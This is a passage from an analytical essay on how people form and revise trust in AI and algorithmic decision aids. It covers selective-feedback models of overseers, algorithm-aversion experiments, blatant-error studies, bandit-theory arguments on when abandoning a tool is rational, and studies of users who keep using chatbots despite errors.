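The bottom row shows the loan officer with the worse system. If she starts with a 60% belief that the system is better, her belief will more likely than not stay at or above 50% and eventually approach certainty. But she may also see a run of defaults early, start relying on her own judgement, and learn from her own loans that the system is worse.

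Being able to overrule the machine improves what overseers learn. In the top row, an overseer who always obeys a better machine is sure to reject it in her own mind, while one who can overrule it keeps returning to it. In the bottom row, an overseer who always obeys a worse machine is sure to be fooled, but one who can overrule it has some chance of finding out that it is worse.

This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 press release from the authors' business school, ESMT Berlin. *Machines can make better decisions than humans* describes trust in a machine as key to learning how to use it, and warns that consistent overriding can reinforce biased learning. But in the model, an overseer who decides everything herself and keeps checking the machine's opinions always learns the truth. When she follows the machine instead, she doesn't find out whether its all-clears were correct. The release is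 more convincing when it argues that frequent overruling need not come from an inherent mistrust of machines, since the doctor in the example has none.

### How this differs from giving up on a system

Unlike someone caught in the hot stove effect, a doctor who thinks badly of the machine still sees its recommendation for every patient and can check it whenever she orders a biopsy on her own judgement. In this model, a low opinion of a better machine therefore can't last unless she stops looking at its recommendations.

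A high opinion of a system is also riskier when its user sees only some of its results. The example in the previous section assumed that people who keep using a system eventually learn its true success rate. The loan officer can use her system for years without learning it, because she refuses the applicants it rejects and never sees whether they would have repaid.

De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider two types of machine that the overseer should combine with her own judgement. The first raises alarms easily, so she should act on an alarm only if she also suspects illness. The second raises few alarms, so she should act on either its alarm or her own suspicion. Suppose she has the second type but strongly believes she has the first. She orders a biopsy only when the machine raises an alarm and she also suspects illness, so alarms are the only machine results she can verify. Any alarm, true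 or false, is more typical of the first type, so each biopsy strengthens her mistaken belief.

### Starting out suspicious

An overseer's initial belief has no lasting effect in most of these cases. The doctor with the better machine goes back and forth whether she starts at 10% or 90%. In the middle row of the table, she reaches the truth from any starting belief except complete certainty, which no evidence can change.

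Initial suspicion does help the loan officer with the worse system. If she starts at 20% instead of 60%, she has at most a one-in-four chance of ever following the system, and she can't be fooled for good unless she follows it. She would still eventually accept a better system, but more slowly.

De Véricourt and Gurkan model two forms of lasting prejudice against the machine, which is different from starting out with little trust in it. In one, the overseer gives her own judgement extra weight when she decides a case. This changes how confident in the machine she must be before she follows it, but the long-run results stay the same as long as she would still follow a machine she knew to be better and overrule one she knew to be worse.

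The other form, in which the overseer exaggerates the machine's errors, does more damage. She multiplies the amount that each error subtracts from her log-odds. If the doctor in the example multiplies it by up to about 2.06, she continues to go back and forth. Above that factor, even the evidence from her own biopsies counts against the better machine on average, and she becomes certain that it is worse.

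The same exaggeration can protect the loan officer. If she multiplies each visible error by at least 4.8, she can no longer mistake the worse system for the better one. But she might also permanently reject a better system. Whether the protection is worth that risk depends on how likely she is to have been given the worse system.

### The evidence in cases nobody checks

These failures depend on the questionable assumption that the overseer learns nothing from cases she does not verify. In the biopsy example, the better machine raises an alarm for 18% of patients and the worse one for 34%. A doctor who knew these rates could tell the machines apart by counting alarms, without ordering any biopsies.

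De Véricourt and Gurkan prove in an appendix that an overseer always learns the machine's type if she uses Bayes' rule on every case, including those where she sees only the two opinions. In the biopsy example, giving unverified cases more than about 43% of their proper weight is enough to keep her from hesitating endlessly.

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, a study of how to make recommendations that people only partly follow, summarises the model as one in which a "(rational) decision maker" can fail to learn how good a machine is. She treats the results she sees rationally, but a fully rational overseer would also use the unverified cases. The model is better read as an account of people who judge a machine only by its confirmed successes and failures, as many busy professionals seem to do.

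However, the model makes the strong assumption that its overseer knows the two alarm rates exactly in advance and only has to work out which type of machine she has. A real doctor would have to estimate those rates from the same incomplete results. She may not know her own accuracy either, since she rarely hears about the patients she wrongly sent home.

Other assumptions probably make the model more pessimistic than is realistic. Some illnesses that a doctor misses show up later, so she eventually learns about some of the patients she did not biopsy. If she learned the truth about every patient, whatever she decided, she would always identify the machine correctly. The model also rules out deliberate checks. For example, a bank could lend to a few applicants its system had rejected. Some would default, but the bank would learn about mistakes that would otherwise stay hidden.

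The model assumes that the machine never changes. The results on whether an overseer "learns" the truth describe what happens after an unlimited number of cases. If a hospital replaces its software every year, she may not see enough cases to learn the truth about each version.

### Evidence from experiments

No published laboratory experiment seems to have tested the model itself. A direct test would let participants overrule a machine case by case, show them the truth only when they acted, and vary how often action was the right choice. The model predicts that participants would waver about relying on a good machine when action is rarely right, and that some would accept a bad machine when action is usually right.

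In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants learned the correct answers and adjusted their reliance to a chatbot's accuracy within a few rounds. In the second, participants were not told the answers. These experiments only partly match a supervisor's situation, because the participants' own decisions did not determine which answers they saw.

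The assumption that people use Bayes' rule looks doubtful. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged from a photograph whether someone was over 21, with advice from an AI model whose workings they could not see. The paper concludes that people may cling to their first view, depending on how confident they were and whether the AI agreed with them, rather than treat the advice as evidence of known strength. But participants received no feedback, so the experiment cannot show how people revise their opinion of the AI after seeing it succeed or fail.

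*Constructivist Coding*, a 2007 paper on learning from selective feedback, is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the model. It found that such feedback did not impair people's performance in a simple decision task. Participants reconstructed their experience from what they knew about the task in general, rather than just recording the outcomes they saw. This suggests that unverified cases may affect people's beliefs after all.

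Whether this would help an overseer depends on what she assumes about the cases she didn't check. If the doctor in the example assumed every patient she sent home was healthy, she would nearly always be right, and she would correctly identify either type of machine. A loan officer who assumed every rejected applicant would have defaulted would usually be wrong. Nearly four in five of the people the worse system rejects would have repaid, and she would count those rejections as correct.

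## Why people may weigh machine errors too heavily

On the harsh-judgement view, even people who see all of a machine's results hold its mistakes against it more than the mistakes deserve.

Showing that people weigh machine errors too heavily requires comparing how they react to machine errors and to human ones. A fall in trust after a machine errs isn't enough, since any error is some evidence that a system is unreliable. According to Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, people trust and use an algorithm less after seeing it err than they trust and rely on a person after seeing that person err.

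### Five experiments with full feedback

The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five experiments, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They predicted how past applicants had ranked among their classmates, using a few facts about each applicant, such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model predicted the rankings from the same facts.

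The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 forecasts and learned the applicant's true rank after each. A second group saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the true ranks. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. All participants then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants, earning $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the applicant's true rank.

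The model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to bet on it. The paper's test statistics imply that the share betting on the model was roughly 40 percentage points lower among people who had seen both sets of forecasts than among those who had not seen the model's.

In two further experiments, participants ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. People's average error on this task was nearly twice the model's. The same calculation gives gaps of about 13 points among 410 people and 16 points in a repeat with 1,036. In another experiment, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's instead of their own, and the gap was about 24 points. Seeing a human's errors did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to bet on the human.

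Selective feedback cannot explain these results. The researchers decided what each participant saw, and participants chose only after seeing the whole series of forecasts, so nobody could miss the model's later successes by giving up on it early. An unlucky sample of forecasts explains little either. Across the five experiments, 83% of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Among those people, Dietvorst and colleagues still found a significant drop in the share choosing the model in three of the four experiments that had a comparison group, the exception being the smaller airline experiment.

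In the admissions task, participants made one choice for all ten remaining applicants and got no feedback while making the forecasts. The experiments therefore measure how people react to a record they have just seen, but not how long the reaction lasts.

### What the participants believed

Participants in the first experiment also estimated how often each set of forecasts would fall within five percentiles of the truth. The true rates in the last row are calculated from the average bonuses.

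| What participants had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither set of forecasts | 46.5% | 37.0% |
| Their own forecasts | 47.6% | 27.2% |
| The model's forecasts | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Both | 36.7% | 31.6% |
| True rate | 17.8% | 13.8% |

People who had seen no forecasts expected far too much of the model and of themselves. Seeing the model's forecasts lowered people's estimates of its performance, but the estimates were still well above its actual performance. By this measure, experience reduced people's overestimation of the model without leading them to underestimate it.

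People's choice not to rely on the model is harder to justify than their beliefs about it. Those who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own rated the model above themselves, 37% to 32%, yet were among the least likely to bet on it. Across the experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model at work. The model apparently had to seem clearly better before people would rely on it.

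People's confidence in their own ability also affects whether they rely on a model. In the second experiment, where everyone saw both sets of forecasts, the researchers paid some participants for coming within 20 percentiles of the actual result instead of five. These participants were about as confident in the model as the others, but they were more confident in themselves, and fewer of them chose the model.

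One result does look like a mistaken belief about the machine. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own had watched the model miss by 4.4 ranks on average, yet they estimated its average miss at 6.5. People who had seen no forecasts guessed 5.1, which was closer. The first group estimated their own average miss almost exactly right, at 8.3. But the smaller airline experiment did not repeat this result, as people who had seen both sets of forecasts guessed 6.1 for the model and those who had seen neither guessed 7.5.

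Participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If they were right, it would make sense to forgive a person's error sooner, because the person would be less likely to repeat it. The admissions task showed little sign of such learning. People who saw both sets of forecasts missed by 26.7 percentiles on average during practice, and participants as a whole missed by 26.6 in the paid round. The assumption that machines don't improve fits a fixed statistical formula better than it fits a chatbot whose maker keeps replacing the model behind it.

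In two forecasting experiments reported in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), participants avoided an AI when its error was larger than the error they expected from a human. The aversion disappeared as the AI's error shrank or the human's grew. Doing worse than participants had expected was not enough on its own to make them avoid the AI. This is some evidence against another possible explanation, that people expect machines to be perfect and feel let down when they aren't. Comparing the machine with a human is reasonable, but people can do it badly if they overrate the human.

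Familiarity may also matter. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* concludes that people judge mistakes partly by which option is the status quo, and that this helps explain why they criticize an algorithm's errors more than a human's. If that is right, this difference should shrink for tasks people now routinely give to AI, and may reverse where doing the work by hand has become unusual.

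### Mistakes that anyone can spot

People react more strongly to some errors than to others of the same size. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman studied blatant mistakes, which even people with little expertise confidently recognize. In four experiments, people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make such mistakes. In two of the experiments, one with a predictive model and one with a large language model, blatant mistakes reduced reliance more than equally large mistakes that were harder to spot.

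In the same two experiments, participants avoided a person who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided the algorithm. This weakens the claim that people hold machines to a special standard. But if a larger share of AI mistakes than human mistakes are blatant, people who treat all blatant mistakes alike will still avoid AI more than its overall accuracy warrants.

Müller-Trede and colleagues found that people worry more about the mistakes they can see in a system's output than about the ones they can't. Someone who checks the output should do the reverse, because she can correct the mistakes she sees. People also avoided the algorithm less after the researchers made them more expert, possibly because people who know a subject well can see how good the rest of the work is.

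The consequences of an error also affect trust when accuracy is the same. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people a series of 14 AI-labelled images with at most one false alarm. They concluded that trust depended on how serious the false alarm was and when it came, as well as on accuracy.

### Failing at what people find easy

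An AI system that can pass a business school exam may miscount the letters in a word. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people interpret such a failure as they would a person's. A person who can't do easy problems usually can't do hard ones either, so a mistake on an easy problem is strong evidence of low ability.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a good assistant fails 2% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, while a poor assistant fails 20% and 80%. An employer who thinks she is equally likely to have either assistant sees one failure. If the task was hard, the chance that she has the good assistant falls to 33%. If it was easy, the chance falls to 9%, because the poor assistant is ten times as likely to fail it. Suppose instead that the assistant is an AI whose failures are unrelated to what people find hard, but whose overall failure rates are the same,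 21% if it is good and 50% if it is poor, given equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. Any failure should then lower the chance to about 30%. An employer who judges the AI as she would a person therefore loses far too much confidence after an easy mistake and slightly too little after a hard one.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the idea with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5, now an old model, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Participants predicted whether ChatGPT would solve one problem, saw how it did on another, and then predicted again. They expected it to do worse on problems that people find harder, though this link was about half as strong as when they made predictions about a human. They also lowered their opinion of ChatGPT more when it failed an easier problem than when it failed a harder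 one.

A field experiment produced a similar reaction among potential users of Dewey, a real chatbot that answers parents' questions. The researchers showed about 900 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. One group saw a wrong answer that was close to the subject, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy. The other saw one that was further off, such as advice on baby food. A separate group of parents had rated the two kinds of answer equally useless.

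The stranger answers lowered parents' belief in Dewey's performance by 80% more, and their trust by 75% more, than the answers shown to the other group. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen the stranger answers chose to receive a link to the chatbot instead of links to articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Only about six people (1.3%) went on to use Dewey, compared with about 15 (3.3%) in the other group, so the difference in use rests on small numbers. Parents had rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so it probably would have helped many of those who turned it down.

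The same habit can also make people overestimate an AI, because success at a task people find hard looks like strong evidence of ability. In another of the Dreyfuss and Raux experiments, participants made 60 choices between an AI and a human for two sets of problems. The AI solved 66% of each set, while the human solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard one. The best policy was to use the AI only for the hard set. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both sets. When the researchers presented it as a neutral black box, 15% did.

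A newer experiment casts doubt on the idea that mistakes on easy tasks reduce reliance more than mistakes on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. Bids averaged $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The average bid was $0.23 when the failures were on simple diagrams and $0.25 when they were on complex ones, a difference that chance could explain.

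Easy failures did lower participants' opinion of AI's general usefulness slightly more than hard ones. The effect on bids may have been weaker because an ordinary adult can draw a diagram with either three boxes or seven, so failing at the simpler one might not look absurd. Participants also saw a summary of the tool's results before they bid, which the employee with the invented figure never had. Anthis and colleagues suggest another reason, that people may accept a system with odd weaknesses if those weaknesses are easy to learn. For example, a user who knows that a tool fails on simple diagrams can draw those herself.

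### From one task to the next

A failure can also lead people to rely less on a system for unrelated tasks. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with one simulated assistant on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants did ten items of each kind, in varying order. After every item, whether or not they had relied on the assistant, they saw its answer and the correct one, and estimated its chance of being right next time.

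Participants carried their impression of the assistant from one kind of task to the next. When their final estimate of its accuracy on one task was ten points higher, their first estimate for the next was about three points higher. A participant who rated the assistant 30 points lower than someone else after the grammar task would therefore start travel planning with a rating about nine points lower. The assistant's true accuracy on the previous task made no difference once the researchers accounted for the participant's impression.

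Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict, since participants knew they were dealing with the same assistant, and a badly made assistant may well be bad at several things. Whether a carry-over of three points in ten is too much depends on how strongly a real system's abilities are correlated, which the experiment did not measure.

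Even reasonable carry-over can do harm once people stop using a system. If the employee had kept using her tool to reformat tables, she would have seen how well it did and could have corrected her opinion of it for that task. Participants in the experiment could not make her mistake because they had to complete all three tasks and saw every result.

### Signs that people react too little

The same experiment contains strong evidence against a general tendency to overreact. Before each task, participants said what they would think of the assistant if its next answer turned out right and if it turned out wrong. The researchers used these replies to work out how firmly each participant held her opinion, and so how far it should move after each result under Bayes' rule. Participants' opinions moved in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as they should have. For example,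 suppose a participant estimates the assistant's accuracy at 70% and holds that opinion as firmly as if she had already seen nine results. After one failure, her estimate should drop to 63%, but at the average rate it would drop only to about 66%.

The figure of one half is an average over successes and failures. People might react too little to both and still give failures more weight than successes, which would be enough to make their opinions of the system too low. But the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that one visible mistake usually destroys trust.

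Bids in the diagram experiment also fell less than the tool's success rate would suggest. Someone who expects the tool to work 90% of the time should pay up to $0.45 for a chance at $0.50, and someone who expects 50% should pay up to $0.25. Actual bids fell by only $0.06, from $0.27 after one failure to $0.21 after five. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected less success than they had just watched. If they thought their own instructions would work only 60% as often, that would explain the $0.27 bid, but bids after five failures should then have dropped to $0.15. These participants seem to have been wary of the tool from the start and fairly slow to learn from its mistakes. Since everyone saw at least one failure, the experiment cannot show how much the first one lowered bids.

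Researchers can also mistake people who never took much advice for people who became less willing to take it after an error. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, participants guessed from photographs whether someone was over 21. The researchers counted the AI as seeming to make an obvious mistake when a participant was at least 90% sure, the AI disagreed, and the participant barely changed their estimate. On the next photograph, participants revised their estimate after the AI's advice 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% otherwise.

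The gap shrank from 11.3 percentage points to 0.7, which could be chance, once the researchers compared participants with themselves at other times and allowed for the round and for how the advice related to the participant's first guess. The original gap looks like a large loss of trust, but people who rarely change their minds also produce more of the moments when the AI seems obviously wrong. Participants did move slightly less far towards the AI's advice, by 0.7 points against an average of 7.0. They never learned anyone's true age, so the AI may often have been right when it seemed obviously wrong. The analysis also covers only the next photograph.

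### How a passing overreaction can last

The evidence supports the claim that some machine errors, especially blatant ones, put people off more than they should. This is narrower than the claim usually attached to algorithm aversion, since people don't overreact to every error. Even an occasional overreaction matters if it comes early and makes people stop observing the system.

In the earlier example of a system that succeeds on 80% of tasks, users who saw two or three failures in their first three tasks left for good. Suppose failures are so vivid that users count each one twice. A user who saw two successes and one failure then counts two of each, estimates a 50% success rate, and also leaves. The share of users who leave rises from 10.4% to 48.8%.

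The table shows users' average final estimate of the system and the share who stay away, depending on how they count failures and on who sees the later results. It assumes that people return if their estimate rises above 50%.

| How users count failures | Everyone sees later results | Only those who stay see them |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly | 80%, nobody stays away | 75%, 10.4% stay away |
| Double in the first three tasks, fairly afterwards | 80%, nobody stays away | 62%, 48.8% stay away |
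| Always double | 67%, nobody stays away | 55%, 48.8% stay away |

With full feedback, even users who always count failures double end up with an estimate of 67%, so they come back. If users weigh failures fairly but see no results after leaving, about one in ten stays away. If they overreact to failures and also see no results after leaving, almost half stay away, whether or not the overreaction would have faded with time.

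The example exaggerates the effect, because not every failure is vivid. If only half of the failures count double, 29.6% of users leave. The result also depends on what people remember. A user who later recalled one failure in three attempts, and didn't overweight it, would estimate a 67% success rate and might return without any new evidence. The employee remembers that her tool invents numbers but not how often it did, so she can't correct her verdict by thinking it over.

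An overseer such as the doctor who orders biopsies still sees some of the machine's successes while overruling it, so she is less vulnerable than an office worker who closes the program and sees none.

A direct test would vary both how vivid a failure is and whether people see the system's results after they stop relying on it, but none of these experiments did. If the two explanations combine as in the table, more people should stop relying on the system at first after a vivid failure than after a less vivid one, whether or not they still see its results. The difference should last mainly among people who no longer see them.

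Dreyfuss and Raux reach a related conclusion in a theoretical model. A firm sees an AI's results only on the tasks it hands over, and it assumes that whatever is hard for people is hard for the AI. An outcome is stable if the firm's choices make sense given its beliefs, and its beliefs fit the results of those choices as well as its mistaken assumption allows. Using the AI for only one of two tasks is never stable, even when it would be the most profitable choice, because a firm that sees the AI beat people at one task concludes that the AI must be better at the other too. If the AI improves over time, the firm adopts it later than it should, and then also uses it for tasks that people still do better.

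## The case that people do not withdraw too much

The missing-feedback and harsh-judgement views both assume that people abandon useful AI systems too readily. There are two reasons to doubt this. Someone who stops using a system after it fails may be making the best decision she can with what she knows. And many people keep using a system after it fails, either because they tolerate errors in a tool they find useful or because they never notice the errors.

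### A perfect learner can abandon the better option

Researchers call repeated choice among options of unknown value a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler learns what a machine pays only by playing it, so trying a doubtful machine means giving up a play on the one that has paid best so far.

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied this idea to a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, restate his question as whether a seller who follows the best possible policy is certain to learn the truth eventually. Rothschild showed that, in general, the seller is not. After enough bad luck with the better price, another try costs more than it is likely to gain, so the seller switches to a different price for good. *Asymptotic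 Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) gives a simpler version, with one option that always pays the same amount and another whose payoff is unknown. Once the learner settles on the known option, her belief about the other stops changing, and there is always some chance that she has settled on the worse one.

An invented example shows how often this happens. An employee can write summaries by hand or use an AI tool. A good tool succeeds on two-thirds of tasks and a poor one on one-third. Each success gains her $5 compared with working by hand, and each failure costs her $5. She starts out thinking the tool is equally likely to be good or poor. By Bayes' rule, each success doubles the odds that it is good and each failure halves them, so all that matters is how far failures are ahead of successes. If she quits when they are ahead by *k*, her average total gain is

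$$\frac{m}{2(1-\delta)}\left[(2r)^k-r^k\right],\qquad r=\frac{3\left(1-\sqrt{1-8\delta^2/9}\right)}{4\delta}$$

Here *m* is the average gain per task from a good tool, $1.67, which is also the average loss from a poor one. The discount factor δ is how much each task matters to her compared with the one before. The term (2*r*)^*k* reflects the benefit of quitting a poor tool, and *r*^*k* the cost of quitting a good one. The best *k* depends on δ. If each task matters 1% less than the one before, all her tasks together matter as much as 100 tasks today.

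| Weight of all her tasks | She quits when failures lead by | Her belief that the tool is good when she quits | Chance that she drops a good tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (only the next task matters) | 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 100 | 5 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

In the second row, a quarter of the people who have a good tool give it up forever, even though they all follow the best policy available. Each person who quits believes there is a 20% chance that the tool is good, and this belief is accurate, since one in five of those who quit is leaving a good tool.

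Staying too long also reduces earnings. With a weight of 100, the best policy gains $70 on average. Quitting as soon as failures outnumber successes gains about $40, and waiting until they outnumber successes by 20 gains about $47. Denrell, whose model explains why low opinions last, agrees that it is "not sensible" to keep sampling an option a fixed number of times once early trials show that it yields much less than the alternatives.

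The argument depends on people caring less about the distant future. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey of the field, lists as a myth that the Gittins index rule leads to incomplete learning. This rule gives each option a score that combines its expected payoff with the value of learning more about it. The survey notes that learning can stay incomplete under discounting, but that Kelly proved in 1981 that the rule leads to complete learning when later payoffs count in full. In the table, too, the chance of dropping a good tool shrinks as later tasks gain weight. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) reached a similarly mixed result for a broad class of problems. Beliefs eventually settle, but not always on the truth, and whether it is best to learn everything depends on the problem.

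In bandit theory, people who think only about the next task do much worse. In the example, they drop half of all good tools. Harrison and colleagues studied sellers who always charge whatever price looks best for the next sale, a common practice among companies that set prices by statistical analysis. Such a seller can get stuck at a price that reveals nothing about demand. In one of their examples, the seller is choosing between two theories of demand, and both predict that half of customers will buy at a price of 1, so she can't learn which theory is right by charging that price. Harrison and colleagues found that two modified versions of this policy avoid the problem. The total expected shortfall of each, compared with a seller who knows the truth, stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive.

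So Rothschild's work alone doesn't justify an employee's decision to abandon a tool for good after it fails on her first try. Her decision is sound if she has few tasks left for the tool, or if a failure does far more harm than a success does good. If she has a thousand summaries to write and failures are easy to fix, she has probably given up too early.

### Rational people with biased opinions

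A defender of the missing-feedback view might reply that withdrawing can be sensible but the low opinion that follows is still a mistake. On this view, the employee forgets that she stopped observing the system after a bad start, so she treats her few results as a fair sample.

Le Mens and Denrell (2011), in *Rational Learning and Information Sampling*, used a model to show that people can form systematically wrong judgements even if they process every result perfectly and know how their sample arose. This can happen when their search is "interested", meaning that they care about the results they get as well as about forming an accurate opinion. For example, a consultant whose only job is to evaluate a tool would test it on 200 reports whatever the first three looked like, but an employee who needs usable summaries would stop once the tool seemed likely to waste her time.

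Le Mens and Denrell also found that a rational person can tend to favour options whose results are easier to see. Suppose two AI tools are equally good, but colleagues use one in shared documents where the employee sees its output every day. If both start badly for her, she will discover that she underrated the shared tool but won't find out that she underrated the other. She will then prefer the shared tool, although it is no better. They use this reasoning to explain why people prefer their own group and popular options. Psychologists had attributed these preferences to faulty thinking or wishful motives.

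This fits the earlier result that most Bayesian learners end up with a lower estimate than they started with, even though their estimates are unbiased on average. Finding that former users underrate a system therefore doesn't show that any of them reasoned badly or should have kept using it, though this is a common inference. Their opinions can still be wrong, so an employer who could easily give them better information would have a reason to do so.

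### When another trial is worth its cost

Whether a former user should go back depends on how likely the tool is to have improved, how much she would gain if it has, and what a trial would cost. A trial is worthwhile if

$$q\,g\,n > C + pL$$

where *q* is the chance that the tool is now good enough to use, *g* is the gain per task if it is, and *n* is the number of tasks she would use it for. On the other side, *C* is the ordinary cost of the trial, and *p* is the chance that the trial causes a serious loss of size *L*.

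Suppose the employee who stopped using the tool after it invented the 31% figure thinks there is a 20% chance that it is now good enough. If it is, it would save her $5 on each of the next 1,000 summaries. The expected benefit of finding out is 0.2 × $5 × 1,000 = $1,000, so she should be willing to spend $300 worth of her time on a trial, which even a 6% chance would justify.

Suppose instead that she can try the tool only on summaries that go straight to clients, with a 1% risk of an error that loses a $200,000 contract. The expected loss is $2,000, which brings the cost of the trial to $2,300, so she should not run it. The trial would be worth running only if the risk were below 0.35%. She could avoid most of this risk through shadow running, which means testing the tool without anyone acting on its output.

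The rule assumes that a trial reliably shows whether the tool has improved. Suppose instead that she recognizes an improved tool only 70% of the time, and that 10% of the time she wrongly adopts one that hasn't improved, which then loses her $5 on each task. The expected benefit falls to $700, and the expected cost of wrongly adopting the tool is 0.8 × 0.1 × $5 × 1,000 = $400. That leaves $300, exactly the cost of the trial. A short trial is therefore worth much less to someone who has trouble telling good output from bad.

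The most informative trial may be one that produces no useful work, such as running the tool on old reports whose figures she already knows. *Asymptotic Randomised Control* points out that many standard methods for bandit problems would never choose such an option, because it never offers the best payoff. People who judge each hour by what it produces may skip such trials for the same reason.

The chance of improvement also grows with time. *Exploratory Decision-Making as a Function of Lifelong Experience, Not Cognitive Decline* describes a game in which one option starts out worth 10 points and the other 20. Each round, the lower option has a 7.5% chance of jumping by 20 points and overtaking the other, and a player finds out only by choosing it. If she stays with the better option for 13 rounds and its value doesn't change, the option she left is more likely than not to be ahead. She should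 check sooner than that, because a failed check loses her 10 points once, while a successful one gains her 10 more points every round until the lead changes again. Similarly, someone who left a chatbot for good reasons in 2024 needs a new reason to avoid it in late 2026.

A decision that is sound for each person can also be bad for the group. Suppose ten colleagues each expect to write 100 summaries. For any one of them, the benefit of a trial is 0.2 × $5 × 100 = $100, so nobody spends $300 on it. The same trial would be worth $1,000 to the group, so an employer can be wrong to leave the decision to individual employees even when each is right to stay away. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes this conflict more generally. Individuals are reluctant to explore for the sake of others, so groups can settle on an inferior option and stop investigating the rest.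 The paper notes that such failures occur with positive probability in a wide range of learning problems.

### People who see errors and stay

Many people keep using a system after it fails. Biele, Erev and Ert (2009), in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, tested how people choose when the options change over time. The typical participant did not learn to avoid the risky option, contrary to what the hot stove effect predicts. Participants were less likely to choose the risky option after losing on it than after winning, but still more likely than after choosing the safe option. This inertia, a tendency to repeat the last choice, would make an AI user slow to leave after a failure and, once she had left, slow to return.

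*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, the interview study that includes Rhonda and her failed presentation, explains in more detail why people keep using AI. The researchers followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025, using video diaries and interviews of about two hours. Among participants who felt that AI had made them more capable, even consequential errors did not noticeably change how much they used it. Sal, a medical student, asked a chatbot for investment advice, discovered only after a long exchange that it had made up a key figure, and laughed it off. Dagmar, a German lawyer, kept using chatbots for translation although she found their errors so believable that she had trouble telling them from correct results.

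Some participants seemed to apply a rough version of the break-even rule. Teddy, a salesman, thought the risk was worth taking if errors were rare and had little impact on him. But he also described dropping ChatGPT when it got stuck on a task and switching to DeepSeek, which solved it at once. Someone can abandon one tool after a failure and still use AI every day, so steady overall use is weak evidence that failures don't drive people away from individual tools.

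The study covers only people who kept using AI. It measured benefit by participants' own sense of having gained, which the researchers acknowledge may be partly illusory. Lila, who lacked confidence in her own judgement, kept revising work emails with ChatGPT and then berated herself for the wasted time. If users blame themselves when a tool wastes their time, more use won't lower their opinion of it.

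In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the perceived and real benefits of using AI in three experiments with 2,691 people. The tasks were very simple, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist, and the chatbot was GPT-4o, now an old model. In one experiment, participants predicted that AI would save 55.7 seconds per task. When the researchers assigned other participants to do the tasks with or without AI, the average saving was 7.5 seconds, which could be chance. On the easier versions, AI made people 10 seconds slower. Writing the prompt took longer than reading the reply, and 41% of prompts were copied from the instructions.

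In another of these experiments, 592 people first did two tasks with AI, two tasks without it, or a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks with the option of using AI. Those who had used it before chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% among those who had worked alone. People who chose AI took about seven seconds longer than those who didn't, and reported slightly more effort. Yet having used AI made participants less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

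Yu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which use encourages more use. Their evidence that this loop lasts is thin, because they measured the choice immediately after the first tasks, and participants may simply have carried on with what they had been doing. The experiment also concerned a tool that was slow for trivial jobs, rather than one that had made a visible mistake. Still, it shows that using a system doesn't necessarily correct an inflated opinion of it. Someone who asks a chatbot to add two numbers never sees how long she would have taken on her own. This lack of feedback helps keep users' opinion of the tool too high.

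### Errors that nobody notices

Use corrects a high opinion of a system only if the user notices its mistakes.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well people notice errors by asking 2,784 participants to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions, copying the kinds of error that language models make on this task. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The first three suggestions were all wrong for half the participants and all right for the other half. Everyone then saw the same seven suggestions, four of them wrong.

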